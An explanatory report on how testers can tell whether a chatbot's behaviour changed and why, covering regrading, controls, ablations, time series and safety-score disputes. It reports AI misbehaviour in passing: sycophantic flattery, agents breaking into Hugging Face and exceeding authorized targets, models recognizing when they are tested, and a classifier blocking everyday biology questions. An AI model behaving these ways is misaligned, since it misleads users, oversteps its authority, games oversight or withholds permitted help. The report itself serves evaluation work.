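| Incident | What users noticed | What had changed | New weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery and approval of bad ideas | The model's training | Yes |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa | The system prompt | No |
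| Claude, August and September 2025 | Worse answers, stray Thai or Chinese characters | Request routing and serving software | No |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Forgetfulness, shallow work | Default effort, handling of earlier reasoning, system prompt | No |

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and users who soon noticed that it flattered them would have been right to infer that the model had been updated. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes together had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The later improvement was harder to interpret, because OpenAI edited the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. A user who saw less flattery on April 28 could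 not have told which step had helped.

Grok's behaviour changed just as abruptly, without any training. Its developer, xAI, stated that early on May 14, 2025, someone made an unauthorized change to the instructions of the version that replies to posts on X. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Someone who saw only the posts could reasonably have suspected new training data.

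The Claude faults of 2025 show why users can disagree about whether anything has changed. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), also from Anthropic, describes three overlapping bugs. One, which began on August 5, at first sent 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. After a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, that share reached 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31. A conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so one person might have had repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing. Another bug inserted foreign characters. The third, in the software that prepares the model's calculations for Google's chips, could cause the system to drop the most likely next token.

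These incidents are a biased sample for estimating how often a change in behaviour comes from a change in the weights. They became famous because their effects were obvious and the providers explained them. The table would not include a small retraining that nobody noticed.

### The complaints about GPT-6 Astra

More recent complaints show how little may be known during an episode. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a Chinese technology report published on September 15, describes forum posts claiming that GPT-6 Astra had become noticeably less intelligent within days of its release. Users writing in Chinese were reportedly affected most, and many believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to a cheaper model. The article attributes the problem to a shortage of computing power.

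Users complained of a decline, and OpenAI released a new version of its ChatGPT and Codex app that day. Some users found that the new version helped but did not fix the problem. The article gives no explanation from OpenAI and no measurements from before and after the supposed decline. Rerouting is plausible, since OpenAI had openly rerouted some GPT-5.3-Codex users earlier in the year, but that precedent is not evidence about Astra. If the new version did help, that would suggest that the problem was in the software around the model, although users who install a promised fix may see an improvement because they expect one.

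The article recommends a web page that asks the model for random numbers and infers which model it is from the pattern. This resembles Miao and colleagues' check on resellers, in which a different system prompt or different settings could produce a false mismatch. Even a real mismatch in one user's session would not show how many other users had the same mismatch.

OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) shows that the company began investigating a possible problem on October 27 and listed three affected parts of its API. The notice does not confirm the complaints about Astra, because it concerns a different model six weeks later and its first entry gives no cause.

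### When both versions are known

A tester who knows which versions are being compared can still misread what changed. In the classic example, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4, both of which customers could request by name. They asked each snapshot whether each of 500 numbers was prime, telling it to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. Over the same months, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent.

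Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then examined the data for *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) and found that all 500 numbers were prime, so accuracy was just the share of numbers that the model called prime. When they tried composite (non-prime) numbers, the March snapshot still almost always answered "prime", and the June snapshot almost always answered "composite". They concluded that neither snapshot could do the task and that the default guess had changed.

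Chen and colleagues later revised the study to include composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy then fell from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June, a smaller drop than before but still a large one. This does not fully fit Narayanan and Kapoor's finding. A model that called every number prime would score only 50 percent on an evenly divided set, so the March snapshot must have done some real checking. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the June snapshot being less likely to follow the instruction to reason step by step. That is still a change in how the model responded to a prompt, and a different prompt might have led it to reason step by step.

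The study's programming test had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as code without any editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June snapshot added formatting marks around its code. That was a serious failure for customers whose software ran the answers directly, but it was almost no evidence that GPT-4 had become a worse programmer, because the test didn't check whether the code solved the problem.

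## What kind of comparison can isolate the cause?

A comparison isolates a cause when the two conditions differ only in that cause, or when every rival explanation would have led to a different result. For a served system, making the conditions differ in only one way usually means changing one layer, such as the system prompt, while keeping the weights, filters, settings, harness and grader the same. When that isn't possible, a control or the timing of the change may still rule out some rival explanations. Outside testers can check their own harness and grader quite well, but they can rarely separate the effects of the provider's layers.

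### Regrading the stored answers

The easiest check is to regrade the saved answers from both dates together, which needs no new requests. If the difference disappears, the original grading produced it. If it remains, grader drift can't explain it, but a harness that cut the later answers short still could.

The grader must also be able to tell answers apart. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient. The new Mistral gave 93 percent of 300 proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each. A tester who regraded both months with that version would find almost no difference between any two systems. Zhang and Yang recommend correcting the scores if a new grader is only harsher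 or more lenient, rescoring the old items if it ranks them differently, and not using it if it no longer distinguishes between proposals. They estimate that about 200 test calls are enough to tell which case applies.

For continuous monitoring, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) adds a fixed set of human-graded answers, called anchors, which the current judge keeps regrading. The anchors never change, so only a change in the judge can systematically shift their scores. When the anchors and the main results move at about the same time, the tester following Li's rule attributes the change to the judge and draws no conclusion about the system. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), regrading only 20 essays caught four of five shifts between judge versions. One hosted judge also became unavailable midway through that study, which is a good reason to grade with a model whose weights the tester holds.

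### An unchanged model as a control

A tester can also send the prompts to a local open-weight model on both dates, using the same harness and grader as for the system under test. If the weights file's hash and the local setup are unchanged, a shift in the local model's scores beyond chance suggests that the harness or the grader changed.

Suppose the tested system's rate of harmful answers falls from 20 percent in March to 12 percent in April, with 500 prompts each month. The control falls from 18 to 13 percent. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the control's change from the tested system's change:

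(12 − 20) − (13 − 18) = −8 − (−5) = −3

Only 3 of the 8 points remain. If the four results are independent, the standard error in percentage points is

100 × √((0.20 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.18 × 0.82 + 0.13 × 0.87)/500) ≈ 3.2

The 95 percent interval runs from about −9.4 to +3.4 points, so the data are consistent with a large improvement, no change or a slight worsening. Without the control, the interval for the 8-point fall would have been −12.5 to −3.5, and the tester would probably have announced a clear improvement. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 3-point effect, the tester would need about 4,600 prompts in each of the four runs, though usually fewer if every run used the same prompts.

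The 3 points measure the effect of a change in the tested system only if both systems' scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, call this the parallel trends assumption. It would fail if, for example, the grader had become more lenient towards long answers and the tested system wrote longer answers than the control. The March test must also come before any early rollout of the update.

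The result also depends on whether the grader's change lowered every rate by the same number of points or by the same proportion. The control's rate fell by 5 points, which is 28 percent of its starting value. If the grader's change lowered every rate by that proportion, it would have taken the tested system from 20 to 14.4 percent, leaving a drop of 2.4 points to explain instead of 3. We can't tell from these four numbers which assumption is right.

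Earlier months provide a partial check. Roth and colleagues warn that tests for diverging trends often miss real divergence, and describe methods that assume the later divergence was no larger than the largest earlier one. If the gap between the two systems had previously moved by up to 2 points a month while neither was updated, the estimate would become a range from −5 to −1, or about −11.4 to +5.4 once sampling error is included.

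The control has to respond in the same way as the tested system to whatever else changed. It can perform worse overall, because a constant gap cancels out. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses a control model to test whether forecasting models have memorized the outcomes they are supposed to predict. The usual check is whether a model scores better on questions from before its training data ends. Four of five leading models failed a check of this kind even though all the questions were settled after their training data ended. They failed because models know more about events close to that date. A control too weak to show the same pattern would make the memorization look larger than it was.

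### Querying both versions at once

If the old and new snapshots are both still available, the tester can send each prompt to both within seconds, in random order. Server load, grader drift and changes to the harness then affect both versions about equally.

*Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes an online design platform's test of a new sampling method against a concurrent control group. Midway through, the platform replaced its several default models with a single newer one, and the control group's server error rate fell from 1.303 to 0.328 percent. After the switch, the error rate with the new method was about 0.38 percent, 15.6 percent higher than the control group's. If the team had introduced the method on the day of the switch and compared error rates before and after, the method would have appeared to cut errors by about 70 percent when it actually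 increased them.

Testing two snapshots at the same time measures how they differ now. This may not match the change users saw when the newer one was released, because the provider may since have put new filters in front of the older one. The provider may also give each snapshot a different default effort setting or filter, in which case the weights may not be the only cause of any difference in the results.

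### Removing a component and putting it back

An ablation removes one component and keeps the rest, as Anthropic did with the lines of Claude Code's system prompt. It shows what the component contributes when the others are present, and these contributions need not sum to the total effect. Suppose a system gives 20 percent harmful answers with neither a new filter nor a new instruction, 18 percent with only the filter, 19 percent with only the instruction and 12 percent with both. Removing the filter from the full system raises the rate by 7 points and removing the instruction raises it by 6, yet adding both lowers it by only 8. Saying that "the filter accounts for 7 of the 8 points" would be misleading, and all four combinations have to be tested to see why.

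Outsiders can try to isolate the cause by varying the settings they control. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions to seven chatbots and their closest API equivalents within seconds of each other, and graded all the answers the same way. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For the five models with publicly circulated system prompts, the team added those prompts to the API requests, and the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, went only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature or top_p made no significant difference, and changing the reasoning effort mattered in only one of eight trials.

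This result makes the sampling settings an unlikely explanation, at least on the two benchmarks where the team varied them. The system prompt could still be the cause, because the circulated texts may have been incomplete or out of date. The chatbots may also have used different snapshots from the APIs. Wang and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't tell these causes apart unless they can intervene on particular layers.

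A reversal removes the change and then restores it. Dallery, Cassidy and Raiff (2013), in *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions*, explain that a single before-and-after comparison can't rule out coincidence, and ask for at least three alternations. In their example, four teenagers with diabetes earned vouchers for testing their blood glucose. The average rose from 1.7 tests a day to 5.7 with the vouchers, then fell to 3.1 without them. To explain this pattern, an unrelated event would have had to start and stop on the same days as the vouchers. But the average didn't return to 1.7, which shows a weakness of the design, since an effect may outlast its cause. In a chatbot, saved memories or long conversations could make an effect persist in the same way.

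Choosing the days at random makes the evidence stronger. If a provider turns a filter on for four randomly chosen days out of eight, and those days have the four lowest rates of harmful answers, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 70.

Occasionally a service produces something close to a reversal by itself. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training knowledge, but it gave August 2026 on September 18 to 21 and again on September 23 and 24. Its judgments shifted on exactly those days. Gradual drift and a lasting news event are poor explanations because the answers returned to normal on September 22. Something in the service probably switched back and forth, but either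 a different model or a different system prompt could have changed both the stated date and the judgments.

### Many measurements around a known date

If nobody can reverse the change, the next best option is a long series of measurements. An interrupted time series analysis estimates the trend before a known date and tests whether later results depart from it. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on January 10, 2005. The paper uses 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute heart problems and estimates that admissions fell by 11 percent after the ban.

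If t counts the days from the update, and X is 0 before it and 1 afterwards, the basic model for the daily rate is

Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂X + β₃tX

β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the jump on the day of the update and β₃ is the change in the trend. The earlier trend matters because if a rate was already falling by 0.2 points a day, its average will be 6 points lower in the 30 days after an update than in the 30 days before, even if the update did nothing.

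The date of the suspected change has to come from a source other than the scores, because some day in the series will always show the largest shift. The tester also has to decide in advance whether to look for a jump or a change in trend. *GardenBench* (2026) describes a daily benchmark whose trial run lasted from July 20 to 28. GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly between July 26 and 27, and on July 29 OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The trial produced about a week of results before the dip and hardly any after it, so the match in timing is worth investigating but is weak evidence that the change caused the dip.

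The test should also stay the same from day to day. Vasilyev shuffled the order of the questions every day but used the same order for both runs that day. Every chatbot's answers differed more between consecutive days than between runs on the same day, and Vasilyev attributes this mainly to the new order.

Even a long series can't separate the effects of two changes made on the same day, such as the release of Claude Opus 4.7 and the new instruction in Claude Code. A control series or a later reversal of one change might separate them.

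### One model name, two hosts

A dispute about DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 shows how much a comparison of routes can establish. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* had reported that R1's reasoning often turned into gibberish. Its author, who posts as Jozdien, had used R1 through OpenRouter, with a host called Targon answering the requests. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) reran the paper's code on the same 100 science questions, three times each, through a different host, Novita.

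| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score (higher is worse) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No Novita answer scored above 5 for illegibility. Jozdien accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper did not adequately support some of its claims.

The rerun is strong evidence that the gibberish was not a fixed property of R1's weights, but it doesn't show what went wrong at Targon. Both hosts apparently served R1 at the same 8-bit precision, so the precision label doesn't account for the gap. The cause might be the chat template, the serving software or the handling of settings. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) treats the host, the protocol, the context limits and the time of measurement as separate parts of a hosted service. Changing the host can alter several of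 these at once. In *Provider Variance*, written for OpenRouter, Clark (2025) acknowledges that the same weights at the same precision should in theory give the same results, but that they differ in practice.

The two runs were also months apart, whereas the Gemini test used both routes at once. A hosted model, GPT-4o, graded legibility each time, so the grader could have changed too, though regrading the saved texts would settle that. Targon no longer offered R1 through OpenRouter, so nobody could repeat the comparison there with both hosts running at the same time. DeepSeek's own API, the obvious reference, had dropped R1 as well. Novita's higher accuracy suggests that its copy was less impaired than Targon's, but not that it matched the original.

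In the rerun, Targon's answers were wrong 78 percent of the time and Novita's 48 percent on the questions where Targon's reasoning had been least legible. That gap overstates the difference between them, because choosing questions by Targon's worst results favours Novita through regression to the mean.

### What only the provider can do

| Comparison | Outside tester | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Regrade saved answers | Yes, from the tester's own runs | Yes |
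| Run old and new snapshots together | While both are on sale | Yes, if it kept the old one |
| Replay past user requests | Only the tester's own | Yes, subject to privacy rules |
| Keep the weights fixed and change a filter | Only with open weights | Yes |
| Revert and restore a hidden prompt | No | Yes |
| Analyse a time series | Yes, but with only the published dates | Yes, with every date |

The provider can run all of these comparisons, so its account of a cause deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. It deserves less weight than a published experiment because the provider decides which changes to investigate and which to mention, and it has an interest in finding a cause it has already fixed.

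A company's explanation is more credible if others could prove it wrong. If Anthropic's explanation of the Claude Code bug is right, sessions left idle for over an hour should have deteriorated while comparable fresh sessions did not, and the problem should have stopped with version 2.1.101. Customers with good logs can check both predictions. An explanation is also more credible if it matches an outsider's earlier warning, as when Parasail confirmed a hardware switch that Leshin and colleagues' monitor had flagged.

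The most useful addition would be a list of every change made in the period, including those the provider considers harmless, because a reader who sees only the suspected change can't judge other possible causes. The next most useful would be the prompts, the answers with and without the change, and the number of trials. An embedded evaluator could go further by choosing which component to revert and testing the result with prompts the company hasn't seen. Gradual rollouts, which Anthropic has promised for changes that might make its models less capable, can also help. If the company picks the first users at random, the remaining users form a concurrent control.

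### From a difference to a sentence

The tester who measured a refusal rate of 81 percent in March and 88 percent in April, on the same 500 prompts, can work through these steps and stop at the last claim the evidence supports.

1. **Compare the rise with chance.** Treating the runs as independent gives an interval of about 2.5 to 11.5 points, so chance is a poor explanation. If the interval had included zero, the sentence would be: "The tests did not establish a change in the refusal rate."
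2. **Regrade both sets of answers together.** If the gap disappears: "The original scores differed, but regrading the same answers removed the difference."
3. **Look at an unchanged control.** Without one: "The measured refusal rate was higher in April, but a change in the test software could explain the rise." If the control moved too, the tester should report the difference-in-differences estimate with its interval and the parallel trends assumption.
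4. **If the control was steady and the harness and settings were the same,** write: "The served system refused more of these prompts in the April test than in the March test." Most outside testers have to stop here.
5. **Look for a dated change.** If a long series shows a jump at a date the provider has published: "The refusal rate rose when the provider introduced a new classifier." The sentence should not contain "because".
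6. **Attribute the provider's explanation to the provider.** If it has not released its tests: "The provider attributes the rise to the new classifier, based on unpublished tests."
7. **Name a cause only after a test that isolates it.** If someone ran the system with and without the classifier at the same time, or switched it off and on repeatedly, and changed nothing else: "On these prompts, the new classifier raised the refusal rate by about 6 points." A claim that new weights caused the rise needs the same kind of test, with only the weights changed.

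## When does the evidence show that a system became safer or less safe?

A finding such as "the new classifier raised the refusal rate by about 6 points" does not by itself show that the system became safer, because blocking more harmless questions also raises the refusal rate. News reports and company announcements use "safer" for at least four different claims.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
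| A safety score moved | Two scores from the same prompts and the same scoring rule, and a gap larger than chance |
| The served system behaves differently | The same surface and settings both times, and a check that neither the grader nor the harness changed |
| The model itself is safer | A test of the old and new weights under identical instructions and filters, covering every kind of harm in the claim |
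| Users face less harm | How often people make each kind of request, how often the system they use answers harmfully, and how much damage those answers do |

A served system can look unchanged even when the underlying model's own refusal rate has changed greatly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model before its November release, including requests for help evading the screening that DNA makers use to catch dangerous orders. With the biology classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1 percent of these requests. With all production safeguards on, the system refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request even without the classifiers.

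A customer who could reach only the full system would have measured 100 percent before and after the fix. The fix still mattered, because an attacker may get past a classifier and OpenAI may turn one off for trusted customers. The fix may not have involved new weights, since SecureBio describes the variants as sharing one underlying checkpoint. Some answers that weren't refusals didn't give dangerous help directly, because the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before continuing, though SecureBio warns that the advice could still transfer.

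Claims about harm to users need information that no prompt set contains, such as how many requests of each kind users make. Total harm is the sum of N × r × h over all kinds of request, where N is the number of requests of one kind, r is the rate of harmful answers to them, and h is the average damage from such an answer. Suppose that the rate for people in distress falls from 2 to 1 per 1,000 conversations, while those conversations grow from 1 million to 3 million a month and h stays the same. The number of harmful answers then rises from 2,000 to 3,000 a month. "Users face less harm" is true per conversation but false in total, so the writer has to say which they mean.

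Providers can estimate N and r from their own traffic, but outsiders usually can't. OpenAI explains in a document on its August updates to GPT-5.6 that it measures safety at the lowest reasoning settings because they cover the vast majority of use. Scores at those settings are more relevant to ordinary users, but they still don't measure harm.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4o

In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, released a comparison of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that CCDH sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers (53 percent) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43 percent). Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* calls GPT-5 "demonstrably a step backwards" on safety.

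The totals do not demonstrate that GPT-5 is less safe than GPT-4o. If the samples are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for the 9-point gap runs from about −3 to +22. A paired test could be much more decisive, but it requires the result for each prompt. The totals show only that GPT-5 alone failed on 11 more prompts than GPT-4o alone did. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.001 if the split was 11 to 0, but about 0.15 if it was 30 to 19. The p-value falls below 0.05 only if GPT-4o alone failed on seven prompts or fewer.

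Landymore lists several requests that GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 answered, including one for a fictional suicide note. Examples chosen to illustrate a decline in safety can't show how many requests GPT-4o answered and GPT-5 refused.

CCDH also found that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation 99 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, so it is good evidence that the two systems behaved differently. Whether the change made the system more dangerous depends on what GPT-5 offered, since an offer to help find a counsellor and an offer of more detail about a drug would both continue the conversation.

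Counting harmful answers also ignores how harmful each one is. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe-completion, a method described in its *From hard refusals to safe-completions*. The method aims for the most helpful answer within safety limits instead of a choice between full help and refusal. Quinn reports that GPT-5 often put warnings beside risky content. If safe-completion replaced some refusals with partial answers, the count could rise even if the worst answers became milder. The count could also rise because safe-completion prevents unsafe answers less well than refusals did, which is what CCDH argued, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). But GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in much besides this method, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect.

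OpenAI replied that CCDH had accessed GPT-5 through the API, not through ChatGPT. It added that the study did not cover improvements from early October, which included an updated model, automatic routing to safer models, and parental controls.

If OpenAI is right about the API, CCDH's test does not show what ChatGPT users received, and MLex's summary is unsupported where it refers to GPT-5 "when integrated into ChatGPT". Describing ChatGPT after the October changes would also require a new test. But OpenAI's reply does not refute the 63 harmful answers. Other companies build products on the API, and their users may not get ChatGPT's additional protections. Answering about half of such prompts harmfully is a serious problem whether or not the previous model was slightly better.

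A defensible report of the dispute would be: "In CCDH's test, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts about self-harm and related subjects, and GPT-4o gave 52. The totals do not establish which was safer. OpenAI says the test used the API and did not reflect its October updates to ChatGPT."

### Two dated versions of ChatGPT's default model

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published two weeks later, provides better evidence. It compares the August 15 and October 3 versions of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, on the same tests. Each score below is the percentage of answers in which a grading model found no violation of OpenAI's content policy.

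| Test | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new test) | 27.3 | 92.6 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT (new test) | 50.7 | 97.6 |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 |
| Sexual content: exploitative | 78.5 | 91.0 |
| Hate: threatening | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| Extremism | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| Attack planning, with images | 100.0 | 99.5 |

These figures weaken part of OpenAI's reply to CCDH. The August version was ChatGPT's default model, and almost one in five of its answers on self-harm instructions broke the policy, so testing ChatGPT instead of the API could still have found violations. But the figures can't confirm CCDH's 53 percent, because the prompts and scoring differ. They also don't settle the original comparison, because OpenAI left out GPT-4o.

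The mental-health result is very strong evidence that the scores rose, but weaker evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Regression to the mean probably explains little of the rise, because OpenAI ran the August version on the two new tests after building them. However, the tests and the update came from the same effort to improve how ChatGPT handles distress, so the update may fit these prompts better than other conversations on the same subject.

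OpenAI also says that the update reduced responses falling short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80 percent. The table implies reductions of about 90 percent for mental health, 95 percent for emotional reliance and 45 percent for the two self-harm tests. The range and the table must measure different things, so neither can be used in place of the other.

The addendum does not give the number of prompts behind the safety scores. It also does not specify whether the two versions ran with the same system prompt and filters, so new weights are a plausible but unproven cause of the difference in scores. The addendum contains no evidence about what happened to users afterwards. A fair wording is: "In OpenAI's tests, the October 3 version of ChatGPT's default model gave far fewer policy-breaking answers to difficult mental-health prompts than the August 15 version. OpenAI did not measure whether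 users came to less harm."

### Gains and losses inside one score

The addendum's main test of text prompts has 13 categories. Their simple average rose 13 points, from 74.6 to 87.8 percent. The two new tests accounted for about two-thirds of that rise. Without them, the average would have risen 5 points, from 81.0 to 86.4 percent. Someone who reported only the average could therefore more than double the apparent improvement by including the new tests.

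The average also hides the slight fall on extremism, which may be chance, since a drop of 0.8 points would be unremarkable even with 1,000 prompts. The increase in made-up answers to factual questions is more concerning. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short questions, their rate rose from 49 to 52 percent. The rise is probably real, since treating the runs as independent gives an interval of about 1 to 5 points. The rise matters to someone who asks ChatGPT about a drug dose, even if the model now responds better to distress.

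The overall rate of harmful answers can fall while the rate for the most serious harm rises. Suppose a test has 800 prompts about insults and 200 about weapons. After an update, harmful answers fall from 160 to 40 on insults and rise from 10 to 50 on weapons. The overall rate falls from 17 to 9 percent, but the weapons rate rises from 5 to 25 percent. Weighting the categories doesn't remove this problem, because the weights express a judgement about which harms are worse, and readers may disagree with it.

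The remedy is to report each category with its count and to include the losses alongside the gains. For the October version, the summary would read, "Scores rose in 12 of 13 categories and fell slightly on extremism, while made-up answers to factual questions became more common."

### Fewer refusals after a classifier update

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic updated Claude Fable 5 so that it would pass fewer biology questions to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the reduction in these fallbacks at about 85 percent. A tester who counted fallbacks before and after the update could have concluded that Anthropic had removed most of a safeguard.

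But Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. It then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. Since most biology questions are harmless, most of the queries that no longer trigger a fallback are probably harmless too. Some users may be safer if a more capable model now answers their health questions.

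The 85 percent figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests get through. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and the new one flags 150 of the same 1,000. The reduction would be 85 percent whether those 150 included all 10 dangerous requests or none of them.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on research content that is harmful or dual-use, meaning it can help or harm people. "Generally" allows for misses, and the announcement gives no miss rate. To tell whether the system became safer or less safe, evaluators would need to compare the share of dangerous requests that each classifier misses on the same test set, including requests disguised as ordinary research. Even if a classifier missed none of 300 dangerous prompts, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 1 percent. Evaluators would also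 need to know what Fable 5 does with the requests that get through, because it may refuse some itself.

A test of safeguards should count both the hazardous requests a model answers and the harmless ones it refuses, because a company can improve either rate alone by making its filter stricter or looser. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark checks whether a model refuses hazardous biology questions and answers harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects, handling unsafe requests more safely and refusing fewer harmless ones.

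The evidence on the August update supports this statement: "Anthropic reports about 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks and says the classifier still generally catches harmful requests. It has not published the miss rates needed to tell whether protection against misuse changed."

### NewsGuard's two failure rates

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots on false claims circulating in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. Over the same year, the chatbots stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard sorts answers into false claims, non-responses and debunks (answers that refute the claim), so the other rates in the table can be calculated from the reported ones.

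| Percentage | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18 | 35 |
| Gave no response | 31 | 0 |
| Debunked the claim | 51 | 65 |
| Repeated it or gave no response | 49 | 35 |
| Repeated it, among answers given | 26 | 35 |

The chatbots therefore spread more falsehoods and also corrected more of them. The overall trend depends on whether a non-response counts as a failure. NewsGuard (2025) included both false claims and non-responses in the 40 percent "fail rate" it reported in its June 2025 audit. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) define failure the same way in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, NewsGuard's multilingual audit. By that definition, failures fell from 49 to 35 percent over the year. But the press release from NewsGuard (2025) announced that the average fail rate had doubled, because it counted only false claims.

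Counting only false claims is the better choice for someone worried about misinformation, since a chatbot that declines to answer doesn't mislead anyone. But the doubling in the rate of false claims doesn't show that the chatbots became twice as bad at recognizing falsehoods, because they also stopped declining questions. If they had answered every question in 2024 and been wrong as often on the declined questions as on the others, they would have repeated false claims 26 percent of the time, so the end of refusals would explain about half the rise. If they would have been wrong on 55 percent of the declined questions, it would explain all of the rise.

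The chatbots also gained web search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the spread of false information to both changes, and NewsGuard describes search as exposing the chatbots to sites that propagandists had planted. That mechanism is plausible, but the audits can't separate its effect from those of the end of refusals, a year of new models, or differences in the news, since NewsGuard draws its claims from what is circulating at the time. Testing the same chatbots on the same claims with search on and off would isolate the effect of search.

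The audit is also small. According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard used ten false claims and wrote three prompts for each: one neutral, one that assumed the claim was true and one that imitated a malicious user trying to get around safeguards. Each chatbot therefore received 30 prompts about only ten subjects, and a third of the prompts were adversarial. The average also covers very different products. The Decoder lists rates of repeating false claims from 10 percent for Claude to about 57 percent for Inflection's model. The results support the claim that chatbots in NewsGuard's audits repeated false claims more often in 2025 than in 2024, but also debunked more claims and had stopped declining to answer, which is narrower than saying that chatbots are twice as likely to mislead you.

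### Prompts the provider has already fixed

A later test can show improvement because the provider has corrected the system's responses to the test prompts without fixing the underlying problem. This can happen without cheating, since engineers are supposed to correct failures that outsiders report, and people copy published prompts onto web pages that may become training data.

To measure how far a fix extends beyond published prompts, a tester can write 240 prompts, run them all and publish a random half. If harmful answers later fall from 63 to 20 on the published half but only from 61 to 57 on the unpublished half, nearly all the gain is specific to the published prompts. If both halves improve by about the same amount, the improvement probably extends to similar requests. An unpublished set works only until the provider learns its contents, which may happen when the tester sends the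 prompts to a hosted system.

Tests that companies build in response to a known incident raise the same problem. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing an impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The comparison is fair only if Astra was also tested without those safeguards.

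Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and how the test based on the Hugging Face incident relates to training and to the incident itself. The card now also states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A careful claim would therefore be that GPT-6 Astra did not exceed its authorized target in that test. A claim that Astra is safer with impossible tasks in general would require tests that resemble the incident less closely.

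### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave well because it recognizes the test. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when Anthropic was testing it. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1 percent of its samples of GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which include more signs of evaluation awareness in the next version than in GPT-6 Astra.

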